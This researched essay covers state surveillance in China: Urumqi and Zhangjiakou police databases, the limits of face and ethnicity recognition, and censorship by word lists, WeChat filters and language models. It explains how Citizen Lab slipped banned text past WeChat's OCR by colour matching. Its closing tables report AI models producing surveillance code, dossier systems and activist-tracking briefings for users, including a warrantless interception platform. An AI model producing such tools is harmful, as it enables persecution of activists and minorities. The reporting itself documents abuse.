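A hotel register lists each guest's identity number, the hotel and the date. A railway's ticket table records an identity number, a train and a seat. Software can pick out the rows with the same number and sort them by time to show a person's movements, such as a train on Monday morning and a hotel in Beijing that night. If the phone company also holds the identity number, the police can add the person's calls and use those calls to find other people.

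*Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) uses a 2018 handbook published by Tsinghua University to describe a platform of this kind. NetAskari is the blog of Marc Hofer, a German journalist who used to work in China. The handbook includes screenshots from the police of Hunan province. Officers there could see hotel check-ins as they happened, journeys by train and plane, and a chart of who had phoned whom. The platform warned them when a "high risk" person arrived in their area. An overview page showed the number of ex-convicts, drug addicts and members of ethnic minorities in a district. Officers needed a login and the right permissions, but no court order.

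The databases depend on each person having exactly one identifier. Some people, such as foreigners, have no Chinese identity number, so the handbook proposes computing a hash from several personal details instead. As with files, a small change gives a different hash, so if a name were among the details, a clerk's spelling mistake would give the same person a second identifier. Hofer writes that many regional officers used to lack the training to enter data properly.

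Platforms also work out who knows whom. Phone records show this almost directly, because every call involves two numbers. Cameras give weaker evidence, because the software can only count how often two people appear together. If two strangers pass the same corner at the same time on all 250 working days of the year, and two friends meet at a restaurant 12 times, a plain count ranks the strangers as the closer pair. A better measure divides the count by the number expected by chance. If each friend went to the restaurant on 12 random days out of 365, they would coincide on about 12 × 12 / 365 = 0.4 days, so 12 meetings is 30 times the expected number. For the strangers, the expected number is 250 × 250 / 365 = 171 days, and 250 is only about 1.5 times that. An ordinary database can do either calculation, after learned models have recognised the faces.

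### Inside the Urumqi database

The leaked database of iTap, the platform Landasoft built for the Urumqi police, has given outsiders their closest look at a working police server. The copy The Intercept obtained is 52 gigabytes and has close to 250 million rows. In just under two years, the police added nearly 11 million text messages, 11.8 million phone call records and seven million phone contacts.

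These figures come to only about three messages and three calls per resident of Urumqi over the whole period, far too few for total surveillance. The police were probably copying messages from the phones they searched, not from the entire network. The record of searches also looks incomplete. The database has just over two million checkpoint stops in two years. At the rate of that one week in April 2018, police in the Qidaowan area, which has under 1 per cent of the city's people, would have made about 214,000 phone searches in two years, equal to a tenth of all the recorded stops. Either Qidaowan was far more heavily policed than the rest of the city, or the table is missing many stops.

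At a checkpoint, the software searches for the person in lists covering nearly three dozen categories, including psychiatric patients and relatives of detainees. It then applies a rule to mark any match yellow, orange or red, depending on how seriously the officer should take it. The police also sort people into trustworthy, normal and untrustworthy, and rank supposed extremists in three degrees of severity. For association analysis they had ZhiPu, a program that draws a person's relationships and shows how interested the authorities are in them. The leaked copy contains so little of ZhiPu's data that it is hard to say what the program computed or how often anyone used it.

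Much of the rest is text that people typed. This includes minutes of weekly "community stability" meetings, notes on visits to detainees' families, and tips from residents, who can earn cash for reporting on one another. Officers in Qidaowan sent in 237 intelligence reports during the same week in April. Police in one part of the city received so many tips that they complained of "filler" that took up manpower, such as reports of children urinating in a lift or of people cheated when buying crabs online, and they listed ten kinds of tip that residents should stop sending. Abduweli Ayup, a Uyghur linguist who lived in Kashgar, remembers an older system in which every group of ten families had to report somebody each week, and those with nothing to report made something up. Any model trained on such records would learn partly from made-up reports.

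At least one of the IJOP's notices to local police reads as if an analyst wrote it, although The Intercept describes them as automated decisions. It concerned a chat group called "Travelers", where the relative of a supposed extremist had seen an offer of free travel. Police were told that the group had over 200 members from ethnic minorities, many of them relatives of prisoners, and were asked to find out the organisers' motives. A program could have counted the members, but the worry about relatives gathering sounds like a conclusion that a person drew from other reports and the IJOP then delivered.

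Police in Xiheba precinct followed up the order and rounded up one Uyghur man. He had never heard of the group and had never travelled within China as a tourist, and the police wrote that they did not suspect him. They still confiscated his phone and assigned a cadre to watch his household, apparently because his eldest sister had invited another couple to a religious discussion group. Police in another district investigated a young woman because a school friend was studying at Stanford, but they cleared her, citing her attendance at flag-raising ceremonies.

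Darren Byler, an anthropologist who studies Xinjiang and reviewed parts of the database, thinks that earlier reporting made the IJOP seem too rudimentary and that its use of machine learning was growing. He points to 935 face scans in Qidaowan in one week and to the rising number of IJOP notices in 2018 and 2019. The face scans show a machine-learning model in routine use. The notices are weaker evidence, because the IJOP may have sent more of them only because it had more lists to compare.

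### The foreign software and the hundred-point score

Kang's investigation for the Associated Press examined the same software through its supplier. The Independent reports that the investigation started from emails and a database from Landasoft, which the freelance journalist Yael Grauer had obtained. Grauer also wrote The Intercept's article, so the two investigations may draw partly on the same leak. The Associated Press also interviewed 16 former police officers, officials and engineers from Xinjiang.

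According to three of the engineers, officials decided after the 2009 riots that the police had missed the warning signs because they could not identify the people they considered dangerous. Xinjiang's databases already ran on American products, but nobody had connected them. The government therefore set out to link records from banks, railways and phone companies, and demanded information on every suspicious person's relatives going back three generations.

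Most of the foreign software was general-purpose. Oracle and Microsoft supplied database programs, and VMware supplied software for running cloud services. Engineers told the Associated Press that the police could not replace these products because of their performance and because existing systems depended on them. IBM's i2, which Kang says Landasoft copied, was more specific to police work. The copy used i2's system for visualizing data, which is more consistent with a program for exploring links than one for forecasting.

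IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has no record of i2 being sold to Xinjiang's police. Kang found emails and marketing posts showing that Chinese agents sold it to police there through the 2010s. Both accounts could be true if the agents did not tell IBM who their customers were.

Landasoft's program put tags on people, such as "went on pilgrimage", "overseas phone" and "unemployed". It alerted the police when someone they had already flagged went out at night or kept logging on to the internet. Simple rules could produce both the tags and the alerts. In February 2018, the IJOP flagged Parida Qabylqai, an ethnic Kazakh pharmacist at a military hospital, for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss thought it was a mistake until he looked her up in the IJOP, and then told her she would end up in the camps.

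The clearest evidence of scoring is a 100-point scale from which administrators deducted points for factors such as growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. They then logged people as high, medium or low risk. If each of these factors took off 10 points, a bearded Uyghur man of 30 would score 70 before anyone considered what he had done, while a clean-shaven Han man of the same age would score 90. Unlike most of the IJOP app's criteria, this score explicitly counted ethnicity.

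Such a score can look statistical even if no statistics went into it. A statistician would set the deductions by comparing people who had carried out attacks with people who had not, to find which factors differed between the groups. Nothing in Kang's account suggests that anybody did this, and an official could choose the deductions without such a study and add them up on paper.

Landasoft's emails show its engineers rushing to fix a bug that was preventing the release of hundreds of people categorised as high-risk. Kang does not explain whether the program had miscalculated their risk or stored it wrongly.

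Kalbinur Sidik, the teacher who saw the "Push Alert" button, and five other former officers and administrators also told the Associated Press that officials in Xinjiang set arrest quotas. Their accounts are much better evidence than that of the single anonymous official who described quotas to Human Rights Watch. Under a quota, a score only has to put people in some order. If a neighbourhood has to detain 15 people, administrators can take the 15 with the fewest points.

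### The platform found open in 2026

In January 2026, Hofer came across the "Dynamic Control Platform for Overseas Personnel", a website for the police of Zhangjiakou, a ski resort city near Beijing that co-hosted the 2022 Winter Olympics. The login page already had a username and password filled in. Within minutes he found his own photograph, taken by the Chinese immigration authorities, with his passport number beside it.

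The Telegraph in May and The New York Times in August both reported on this platform, which tracks foreigners. HRIC (2026), a weekly brief from Human Rights in China, links The Telegraph's story to the Zhangjiakou police, and The Sydney Morning Herald's *The mysterious database that provides clues to China's foreign surveillance* confirms that The Telegraph worked from Hofer's data. *«Зашел на сайт — а там мое фото и номер паспорта»* (Antipov, 2026), a detailed Russian summary of The New York Times's findings, gives the same platform name, city and discoverer. The two reports are therefore not evidence of two systems, although The New York Times did some checking of its own.

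The database had nearly 12,000 entries. About 700 were for foreigners living in Zhangjiakou, and more than 300 were for foreign journalists, most or all of whom had been based in Beijing around 2021. Profiles had fields for address, visa, employer and sometimes religion, as well as hospital visits, petrol purchases, flights, and train carriage and seat numbers. The platform grouped citizens of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as the "Five Eyes", after their intelligence alliance, and had another category for people from "key countries", which included Egypt, Iran and Israel. It also took in photographs from the face-recognition gates of a ski resort.

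NetAskari writes in *Sharp Eyes* that this was a test system with no live data. Many functions were only sketched, and its automatic reports still contained stray formatting code, so it is hard to know whether to trust any one entry. The New York Times checked the records of seven people and found that their passport and personal details were genuine. One record misspelled a former correspondent's name but had the right passport number, so a search for the correct name would miss it, but matching records by passport number would still work. Camera sightings are harder to check. The platform listed 78 sightings of Sophia Yan, The Telegraph's former China correspondent, at one intersection. These may be real sightings loaded from another police database, or partly sample data attached to a real person.

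The platform marked some people, including Yan, as "trackable". Zheng (2026), in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*, reports for DW that the system can automatically warn police when such a person enters their area. Such a rule would be simple and quite feasible, but no outsider has seen the system send a warning. Zheng also writes that the authorities can "perfectly anticipate" a journalist's itinerary, which goes well beyond what a test system could show.

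The platform assigned each person a "risk level", but everyone Hofer saw there had the same one, 63 per cent. A working model would give different people different scores, so this was almost certainly a placeholder. The network charts Hofer saw linked people by how often cameras recorded them together, which takes only counting. In some sightings, the person was marked as identified by face recognition, the only learned model visible in the platform.

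The platform's records show logins from eight police stations in Zhangjiakou and three units elsewhere, but it is also unclear whether these were everyday use or a trial. The New York Times linked the platform to Origin Dynamic, a Beijing company that is partly owned by a city government and had applied in 2023 to patent an almost identical interface. Neither the company nor the Zhangjiakou police responded to the newspaper. Somebody changed the site as late as April 2026, and it was offline by May.

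### How far AI has got into police analysis

Chinese officials have been promising AI prediction for most of a decade. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) reports that the retiring security chief, Meng Jianzhu, briefed the country's top leaders in 2017 on using AI to predict threats to social order. *AI-empowered safety*, an August 2026 article in the state magazine Beijing Review, called AI a main driver of public safety, listed "predictive crime prevention" among its uses, and noted that criminal cases had fallen by 12.8 per cent in 2025. That fall does not show that AI predicted any particular offence, because crime can fall for many reasons.

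Published evidence of learned prediction consists mostly of plans. In 2019 the electronics company Hisense filed a patent for building "holographic" profiles from a knowledge graph, which is a database of people and things and the relationships between them. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a more ambitious patent for a system that flags incidents as they start to develop and reviews the footage of those it missed in order to improve. This system would learn from its errors, but it would learn to detect incidents early rather than forecast them. China Media Project adds that over the past year many Chinese institutions have proposed feeding cameras, social media posts and social services reports into AI models for predictive policing. Some of these systems may now be running.

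The evidence of AI is better for the steps before prediction. The Tsinghua handbook describes basic machine learning for putting data in order. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that computer vision is the most active area of AI research by China's security forces. Most of that research comes from the military, so it is only a rough guide to the police. The closest thing to a documented crime-prediction model in Xinjiang is the electricity prototype that CETC's researchers tested with the police.

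The latest assessment, *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei and Rinaldi, 2026), comes from the American think tank RAND. It examines "intelligentization", the Chinese term for bringing AI into internal security work, and describes it as "a workaround, not a restructuring". Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security, but the agencies that carry out the work remain fragmented. AI platforms are meant to let the central leadership see more of what these agencies do without merging them.

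Human Rights Watch's *China Police Big Data Systems Violate Privacy, Target Dissent* (2017) reports that the Ministry of Public Security ordered police in 2015 to pool their data in provincial "Police Clouds", which would feed a national database. Tianjin's, the most expensive in the tenders, cost about 4 million US dollars. Five years after the order, ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 purchasing notices and still found coordination "partial at best". This helps to explain why linkage has been such a struggle. Prediction would be difficult too, because a model can only learn from records that reach it, and better software can't make up for records that a police force keeps to itself. Much may have changed since 2020, particularly during the pandemic, which Hofer thinks improved the tracking systems.

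Mei and Rinaldi also warn that the push for AI may create new vulnerabilities. Greg Walton of SecDev, a Canadian research company, argues that every new system and supplier on the Zhangjiakou platform adds another place where somebody can copy the data, make a configuration error or leave the data open to the internet.

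## Face recognition: verifying, searching and sorting by ethnicity

Face recognition is the one machine-learned model that outsiders have found in several of these police systems, and it works. Engineers can train it on millions of photographs with known answers, because two pictures either show the same person or they don't. Nobody has comparable data for training a model to predict who will become a terrorist.

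A face recognition model turns each photograph into a list of numbers called a template. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, engineers train the model on pairs of photographs, adjusting it until pairs of the same person get a high similarity score and pairs of different people get a low one. The model can then compare people whose photographs weren't used in training. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and the software treats any pair that scores above it as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones.

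### Is this the person on the card?

Verification compares one face with one photograph, as a passport gate does. It is the easiest task because the person usually stands still and faces the camera, and there is only one photograph to match wrongly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests these products, sets a default of one false match per million comparisons. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports on a middling product among the more than 350 tested. In its best category, where it came 112th, the product failed at that setting to match 1.08 per cent of pairs of border photographs showing the same person.

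Human Rights Watch (2019) found that the face check in the IJOP app compares a person's face with the photo on an identity card, or compares the photos on two documents. An officer can't use it to pick a stranger out of a crowd. The log-in function contained separate Face++ code, which was inactive and not connected to the screens police would use.

Even this easy task produces errors when police repeat it often enough. If officers had run a face check at each of the two million checkpoint stops in the Urumqi database, a miss rate of 1.08 per cent would have produced about 21,600 false mismatches between person and card. The app treats such a mismatch as grounds for suspicion.

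### Who is this?

Identification, or one-to-many search, compares a face with every photograph on a list. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that this is harder than verification because, if the person is not on the list, the model has to give every entry a low score, so each extra entry is another chance of a false match.

If each comparison has a chance *f* of a false match and the comparisons are independent, the chance that searching a list of *N* people for someone who is not on it produces at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. This is close to *f* × *N* when that product is small. The figures in the table are for NIST's default *f* of one in a million and a hypothetical camera that scans 100,000 people a day, none of them on the list.

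| People on the list | Chance of a false alarm per person scanned | People wrongly flagged per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 63,000 |

Suppose ten people on a list of 10,000 walk past the camera. The software would probably flag all ten, but their alerts would be mixed in with 1,000 false ones. How many false alerts police have to check depends on how many faces they scan. Officers in Qidaowan, the Urumqi district in the leaked database, made 935 face scans in one week. With a list of 10,000, that would produce about nine false alerts, few enough to check by hand.

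Operators of large lists therefore raise the threshold. To keep false alarms to one search in a hundred on a list of 12 million people, the chance of a false match in each comparison has to be below about one in 1.2 billion, which is about 1,200 times stricter than NIST's default. Raising the threshold also makes the software miss more real matches.

### How accurate the software is now

The best products now miss very few listed people. The Japanese company NEC (2026) reported an error rate of 0.06 per cent on still images of 12 million people in NIST's results of February 2026. The figure comes from the part of the test that uses a threshold, so it is probably the share of listed people the software missed while keeping false alarms rare. NEC does not give the corresponding false alarm rate. By August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) was reporting first place in the 12-million test. It had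 also cut its errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry.

Chinese police cameras probably fail less often now than they did in 2018, so older results are a poor guide to them. The Federation of American Scientists reports that face recognition error rates in controlled settings have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations. Biometric Update's *NEC tops several NIST facial recognition vendor test categories* reported that even in an earlier round of NIST's tests, NEC's miss rate rose only from 0.26 to 0.31 per cent as the database grew from 640,000 to 12 million templates.

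The test photographs are much better than what a street camera captures, though. The Federation of American Scientists puts errors in controlled settings at about one in 1,000, but writes that accuracy on surveillance images is much lower and harder to measure. People look down, wear hats and walk through shadows, and mugshot benchmarks do not measure how much this affects accuracy at a particular crossroads.

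Average accuracy also hides large differences between groups. NIST searched a database of about 350,000 people and compared false alarms by sex and region of birth. With one algorithm, East Asian women who were not in the database set off false alarms about 200 times as often as Eastern European women. This is partly because the database contained 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women. If false matches are mostly with people of the same sex and origin, that difference explains a factor of about 3.4. The remaining factor of about 60 would come from the algorithm having trouble telling East Asian women apart.

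West African women had 19 times as many false alarms as Eastern European women, although the database held only 10,675 West African women. That is about 50 times as many per database entry, so the algorithm was nearly as bad with West African women as with East Asian women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so a police force can avoid most of this problem by choosing its supplier carefully.

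NIST has no separate figures for Uyghurs, and a Chinese company that trains its model on Chinese faces might get quite different results. But if most people on a watch list are Uyghurs, most of the innocent people the system flags will probably be Uyghurs too, even if the model is equally good with every group.

### Searches on the street and wrongful arrests

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has an app for this kind of search, called Mobile Fortify. The Federation of American Scientists reports that ICE uses face recognition to identify people and determine their immigration status, and warns that a wrong match could lead to the detention or deportation of an American citizen. Identifying a stranger during a stop is harder than verifying a traveler at a passport gate, because the software has no claimed identity to check and the person may not cooperate.

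NIST distinguishes between face searches with a threshold, which suit automatic uses such as boarding an aircraft, and searches without one, which return the most similar faces for human reviewers to judge. A search without a threshold always returns somebody, even when nobody in the database is a good match. That may be acceptable for a detective with a week to check the names, but it is much riskier for an officer deciding on the street whether to detain someone.

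Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the software is often better than people at comparing faces and tends to make mistakes on difficult pairs. An officer reviewing a false match is therefore likely to see two people who look alike, matched by a system that is usually right.

By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been tied to face recognition, most of them of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he didn't commit. The software had returned him as a possible match for a grainy photo of a hooded person with a partly hidden face, and police arrested him without corroborating evidence. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant.

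The nine documented cases are few beside the 2,878 arrests that New York's police made with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it. Other cases may not have been uncovered, however, so the count can't be used to work out an error rate. Shops have produced many more false alarms. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used the technology from 2012 to 2020 to spot supposed shoplifters, and US regulators found that it had generated thousands of false matches. In one case, staff searched an 11-year-old girl. Poor photographs and badly trained employees contributed, so a better algorithm would have solved only part of the problem.

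### What group does this face belong to?

Attribute sorting assigns a face to a category, such as an age band or an ethnic group, without identifying the person. Much of the evidence that Chinese companies built it to detect Uyghurs comes from IPVM, an American trade publication that covers surveillance equipment. In *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, Healy (2021) told the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, that companies often market ethnicity detection as an extension of face recognition although it is a separate technology. Building a Uyghur detector requires collecting and labelling thousands of Uyghur faces, which Healy thinks takes thousands of hours.

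Hikvision, a camera maker that CETC controls, advertised for staff to label images and video at an armed police camp in Urumqi, and required applicants to be Han. When IPVM asked about the advertisements, Hikvision deleted them and said the jobs were to serve commercial customers. It is unclear whether the work had anything to do with detecting Uyghurs.

IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes a test report dated 8 January 2018, which IPVM found on Huawei's website through Google. Huawei had tested Megvii's face recognition on its own video equipment, and the report lists a "Uyghur alert" among the basic functions that passed. Huawei replied that this was only a test and had "not seen real-world application", and later added that it does not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. Megvii said its products were not designed to target or label ethnic groups,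 and China's foreign ministry called IPVM's report "purely slander".

The document is good evidence that the function existed, but it does not mention any place where police used it. Huawei's broader denial is harder to accept. In July 2018 the company and the Chinese Academy of Sciences applied for a patent on a system that would classify passers-by as Han or Uyghur. The application suggests that Huawei had worked on the idea, though it does not prove that a product exists.

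The evidence on Dahua, another large camera maker, comes from code and manuals. In November 2020, the engineer Serge Bazanski found the line `EM_NATION_TYPE_UYGUR = 1` in a software kit Dahua had published for developers. Uyghur was the only ethnicity named in the code. Dahua removed the code and told the South China Morning Post that it did not sell products with an "ethnicity-focused recognition function". Three months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Major camera company can sort people by race* (2021) reported on support documents for Dahua's police platform that the newspaper had received from IPVM. The documents mention a "real-time warning for Uighurs" several times and state that it needs equipment able to report "Uighur attributes". The manuals are stronger evidence than the code, because a company has little reason to tell police customers how to use a function it doesn't offer them.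 The newspaper could not establish whether anyone had used the function, and Dahua did not answer its questions.

Police forces outside Xinjiang were asking for software that could distinguish Uyghurs. Healy cites tenders with this requirement from Yulin in Guangxi, Suqian in Jiangsu and a project in Gansu. IPVM identified a dozen police departments that it says were using such software.

Companies and officials made modest claims for the accuracy of ethnicity recognition. IPVM found that draft government guidelines in 2017 required only 70 per cent accuracy. Hikvision advertised a camera as at least 90 per cent accurate. It later acknowledged offering minority recognition and said it had removed the function, according to IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled*. These figures are several years old, and a model trained today would probably do better.

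Suppose a camera in a city outside Xinjiang scans 100,000 people, 100 of them Uyghurs, and classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly. It raises 90 correct alerts and 9,990 wrong ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is for a Uyghur. With 99 per cent accuracy there would still be about ten wrong alerts for each correct one. In a town in southern Xinjiang where 90,000 of the 100,000 people are Uyghurs, nearly all the alerts would be correct even with 90 per cent accuracy, but the camera would be flagging most of the population.

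The software can still help police profile people. In the city outside Xinjiang, it would reduce 100,000 faces to about 10,000, which an officer could look through by eye. Correct alerts also do harm, because they lead police to stop people for being Uyghur.

Some of Dahua's categories cannot be identified from a face alone. One of its policing tools lists "Uighurs with hidden terrorist inclinations". Such inclinations are not visible in a photograph, so someone must have decided beforehand who belongs in that category, and the camera can only look for those people. The support documents also mention a warning for "non-local Uighurs". A face does not show where someone is registered to live either, so the system would have to find the person's record or check that they are missing from a local list. If it finds the record, police may not need the ethnicity detector, because a database like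 Urumqi's already marks who is Uyghur.

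## Judging what people write and post: word lists, classifiers and language models

Chinese software has searched people's writing for banned content since at least 2009. Early programs checked for words on a list. By 2026, some Chinese police and security offices were using language models to rate how politically sensitive posts were.

### Green Dam's lists and skin tones

In 2009 the Chinese government planned to require a program called Green Dam on every PC sold in the country from 1 July. The stated purpose was to protect children, but the OpenNet Initiative noted in *China's Green Dam* that the program could also block political and religious content. According to Li, Chan and colleagues, its makers included Jinhui, which presented itself as an expert in recognising pornographic images, and Dazheng, a spin-off of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which said it had invented a "hierarchical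 network of concepts" for translating and filtering Chinese messages.

Wolchok, Yao and Halderman took the program apart at the University of Michigan and described it in *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* (2009). The text filter relied on three scrambled files of banned words, which the team decoded. The files contained obscenities and political phrases, such as references to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. If someone typed one of these phrases, Green Dam closed the program they were typing in. The team also found what looked like a word list for a more sophisticated method of processing sentences, so Dazheng's concepts may have been in the program, but the filtering they saw working used the lists of banned words.

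The image filter reportedly flagged pictures with large areas of skin colour, except for close-ups of faces. A rule like that would probably flag a baby in a bath and miss a black-and-white nude. Jinhui used a file from OpenCV, a free image-recognition library, to find the faces. The file is a model that other people had trained on example photographs, so even Green Dam contained some machine learning. Several of its lists of banned websites came from CyberSitter, an American filtering program. The developers had apparently also copied a CyberSitter news bulletin from 2004 by mistake.

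Green Dam's security flaws let any website a user visited take control of the computer. After the makers fixed this, the Michigan team needed just over an hour to find another way in. Global Voices reported at the time that Chinese volunteers who tested the program together found it had no effect in the Firefox browser. This seems to conflict with the Michigan finding that it monitored every program that used Windows' standard networking functions, though the two groups may have tested different features. Bugs and protests delayed the nationwide rollout, according to Radio Free Asia's *Green Dam Flooded with Problems*.

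### TOM-Skype's two lists

TOM-Skype was a Chinese version of Skype, run as a joint venture with TOM Online. It checked chat messages on the user's own computer, which therefore needed a copy of the word list. Knockel, Crandall and Saia decrypted the lists in *Three Researchers, Five Conjectures*. In *Chat program censorship and surveillance in China*, Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues then worked out where TOM-Skype and another chat program, Sina UC, downloaded their lists. They fetched new copies every day for over a year and a half and compared the changes with the news.

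Citizen Lab explained in *China Chats* (2013) that TOM-Skype could censor a message containing a listed word, report it, or do both. In CIO's *Skype instant messaging in China is censored, spied upon*, Jeffrey Knockel called surveillance without blocking "much sneakier", because a user whose message arrives normally has no reason to suspect anything. The program at first reported only the sender of a suspicious message, but later versions also reported the recipient.

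Word lists are easy to understand and to evade. Knockel regularly published decrypted keywords, and anyone who knew them could avoid using them. Word lists also produce false matches. "Six-four" is a common shorthand for 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen protests, but the same two Chinese characters appear in the number 164 written out digit by digit. A list can reduce such errors by requiring two terms together. WeChat, China's most popular chat app, has blocked "national leader" in combination with "unlimited extension", a reference to Xi Jinping staying in power.

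### WeChat's picture filter

WeChat's filters run on the servers of its owner, Tencent, so the phone holds no list to extract. Citizen Lab tested the filters by sending pictures from a foreign account and checking whether an account with a mainland Chinese number received them. Tencent hides a filtered picture only from mainland accounts and doesn't tell the sender.

Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This* (2018) describes two image filters in Moments, the part of WeChat where people post to their friends. One extracts any text in a picture and checks it for banned words, and the other compares the picture with a blacklist of images.

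The team worked out the first step of the text filter by experiment. Software that reads text from images usually converts them to shades of grey first, and a common formula for brightness is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. On a scale of 0 to 255, pure red becomes 0.299 × 255, or about 76. The team put red text on a grey background of brightness 76. People could read it easily, but after conversion the text and the background were the same grey. When the team used this formula to choose the background, the banned text got through in all six colours they tried, while two other formulas worked only for some colours. In a larger test, all 150 images got through.

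The image filter could still match a blacklisted picture after some changes, but it did not use a learned model to recognise what a picture shows. A new photograph of a banned subject would match only if it resembled one on the blacklist.

Both filters took several seconds, which is too slow for a chat. Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This 2* (2019) describes how Tencent avoided this delay with MD5 hashes, the method that Jingwang Weishi and Fengcai use to search phones. When someone sends a picture, the server computes its hash and blocks the picture if the hash is on a list. If not, the picture goes through, and the slower filters examine it afterwards. If they find it sensitive, the server adds its hash to the list. When the team changed only the hidden data attached to a banned picture, the picture arrived the first time, but WeChat blocked the same file seconds later.

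This largely makes up for the weakness of exact matching, because WeChat's users supply the altered copies by sending them, and each copy gets through only once.

To confirm that the hashes were MD5, the team used a known flaw that lets someone construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. They made such a pair from a banned picture of the dissident Liu Xiaobo and Citizen Lab's logo. After they sent the picture of Liu, WeChat blocked the logo as well. This method only works if someone can alter both files in advance, so nobody could use it to block a picture already circulating.

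WeChat still blocked 111 pictures in at least one of three settings: 109 on Moments, 109 in group chats and only 36 in chats between two people. Citizen Lab took this to mean that Tencent considers private conversations less risky.

### What a language model adds

A learned text classifier is one step beyond a list. Engineers collect posts that censors have already sorted into allowed and banned, and a program works out how strongly each word indicates a banned or an allowed post. Suppose it gives "4 June" 3 points, "square" 2 and "dancing" minus 4, and flags any post that scores above 2. A notice that square dancing, a popular pastime among Chinese pensioners, will move to a new place on 4 June scores 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 and gets through. A list that banned "4 June" together with "square" would have blocked it. But the classifier can only score words that appeared in its examples, so each new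 topic needs a new batch of sorted posts.

A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of general text, so an operator can describe what to look for in ordinary sentences and change the target by editing the instruction. It can also recognise a subject that the writer never names. The three methods would probably treat these invented posts as follows:

| Post | Word list | Trained classifier | Language model |
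|---|---|---|---|
| "From 4 June, square dancing moves to the east gate" | Flags it | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| "Thirty-six years today, and my aunt still lights a candle for her boy" (posted on 4 June 2025) | Lets it through | Lets it through | Flags it, if it also gets the date |
| A nickname for the anniversary that a chat group invented yesterday | Lets it through | Lets it through | Lets it through, unless the context gives it away |

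Language models can also translate, summarise hundreds of posts on one page and write the result up in an official format. This may be more useful than better detection to an office that has to send its superiors a daily report.

### The leaked labelling instructions

Marc Hofer, the journalist who found the Zhangjiakou police platform, had earlier found evidence that someone in China was using language models in this way. China Media Project (2025) reports that he found hundreds of gigabytes of data on an unsecured server linked to the search company Baidu. The data included articles, each with the same instruction for a language model to act as "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management". Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports 133,000 items and 38 categories, and describes instructions for ranking sensitive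 content.

Nobody has established who built the system. Baidu also rents out servers, so the location is weak evidence of who owns the system. The data show that somebody was using a language model to sort articles by political sensitivity, but not that any platform deleted posts as a result. The word "annotator" suggests that the labels may have been meant as training data. Running a large model on every post is expensive, but its labels for 133,000 articles could train a small classifier that is cheap enough to run on everything.

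RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reports that software scans every post on Chinese platforms first, but that the system still depends on hundreds of thousands of human moderators.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic saw their users do

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, keep records of what people ask their models, and both have banned accounts over surveillance. OpenAI described the first case in *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), two more in *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) and another in *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026). Anthropic described its cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

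| Source | What users attempted | What they got from the model | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2025 | A tool to find calls for protests about China on X, Facebook and other sites | Sales pitches and corrected code | Unknown |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A "probe" to scan foreign platforms for political, ethnic and religious content | Promotional material and project plans | OpenAI could not verify it |
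| OpenAI, October 2025 | Comparing transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghur-related people | A general proposal | OpenAI could not verify it |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | A system to collect posts by "key persons" and send risk alerts | About 500 words, with general advice on storing data | Only a concept |
| Anthropic, China | A city's cyber police monitoring posts and searching a government surveillance database | A working process that produced daily reports | Yes |
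| Anthropic, China | A state security bureau following activists abroad | Daily briefings and a staff manual on using AI | Yes |
| Anthropic, China | A probable contractor rating news and posts by political sensitivity | Briefings from 15 to 30 or more articles a day | Apparently, for government clients |
| Anthropic, Iran and the Gulf | A commercial vendor sorting social media users by location, group and politics | Labels for about 25 posts at a time | Pilot only |
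| Anthropic, Iran | Security units mapping opponents and harvesting identities | An analysis of 155,216 tweets that named 39 accounts, and a browser extension disguised as a prayer-times tool | Yes |
| Anthropic, Mali | A consultant building a phone interception platform for state intelligence | Design and code | Yes, with other models |

OpenAI mostly caught people writing about surveillance tools, while Anthropic caught several offices using them. Timing alone doesn't explain the difference, because OpenAI's June 2026 case never got past the concept stage. Each company also sees only the use of its own products, and OpenAI calls its cases a limited snapshot.

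In OpenAI's first case, the code most often listed Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download, as the model behind the monitoring tool. ChatGPT only helped build it. Similarly, a single consultant used Claude to write the Malian platform, which covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and uses models on its own computers to write dossiers about people. At the consultant's request, the component that writes the dossiers does not require a warrant. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but this did not affect the finished system.

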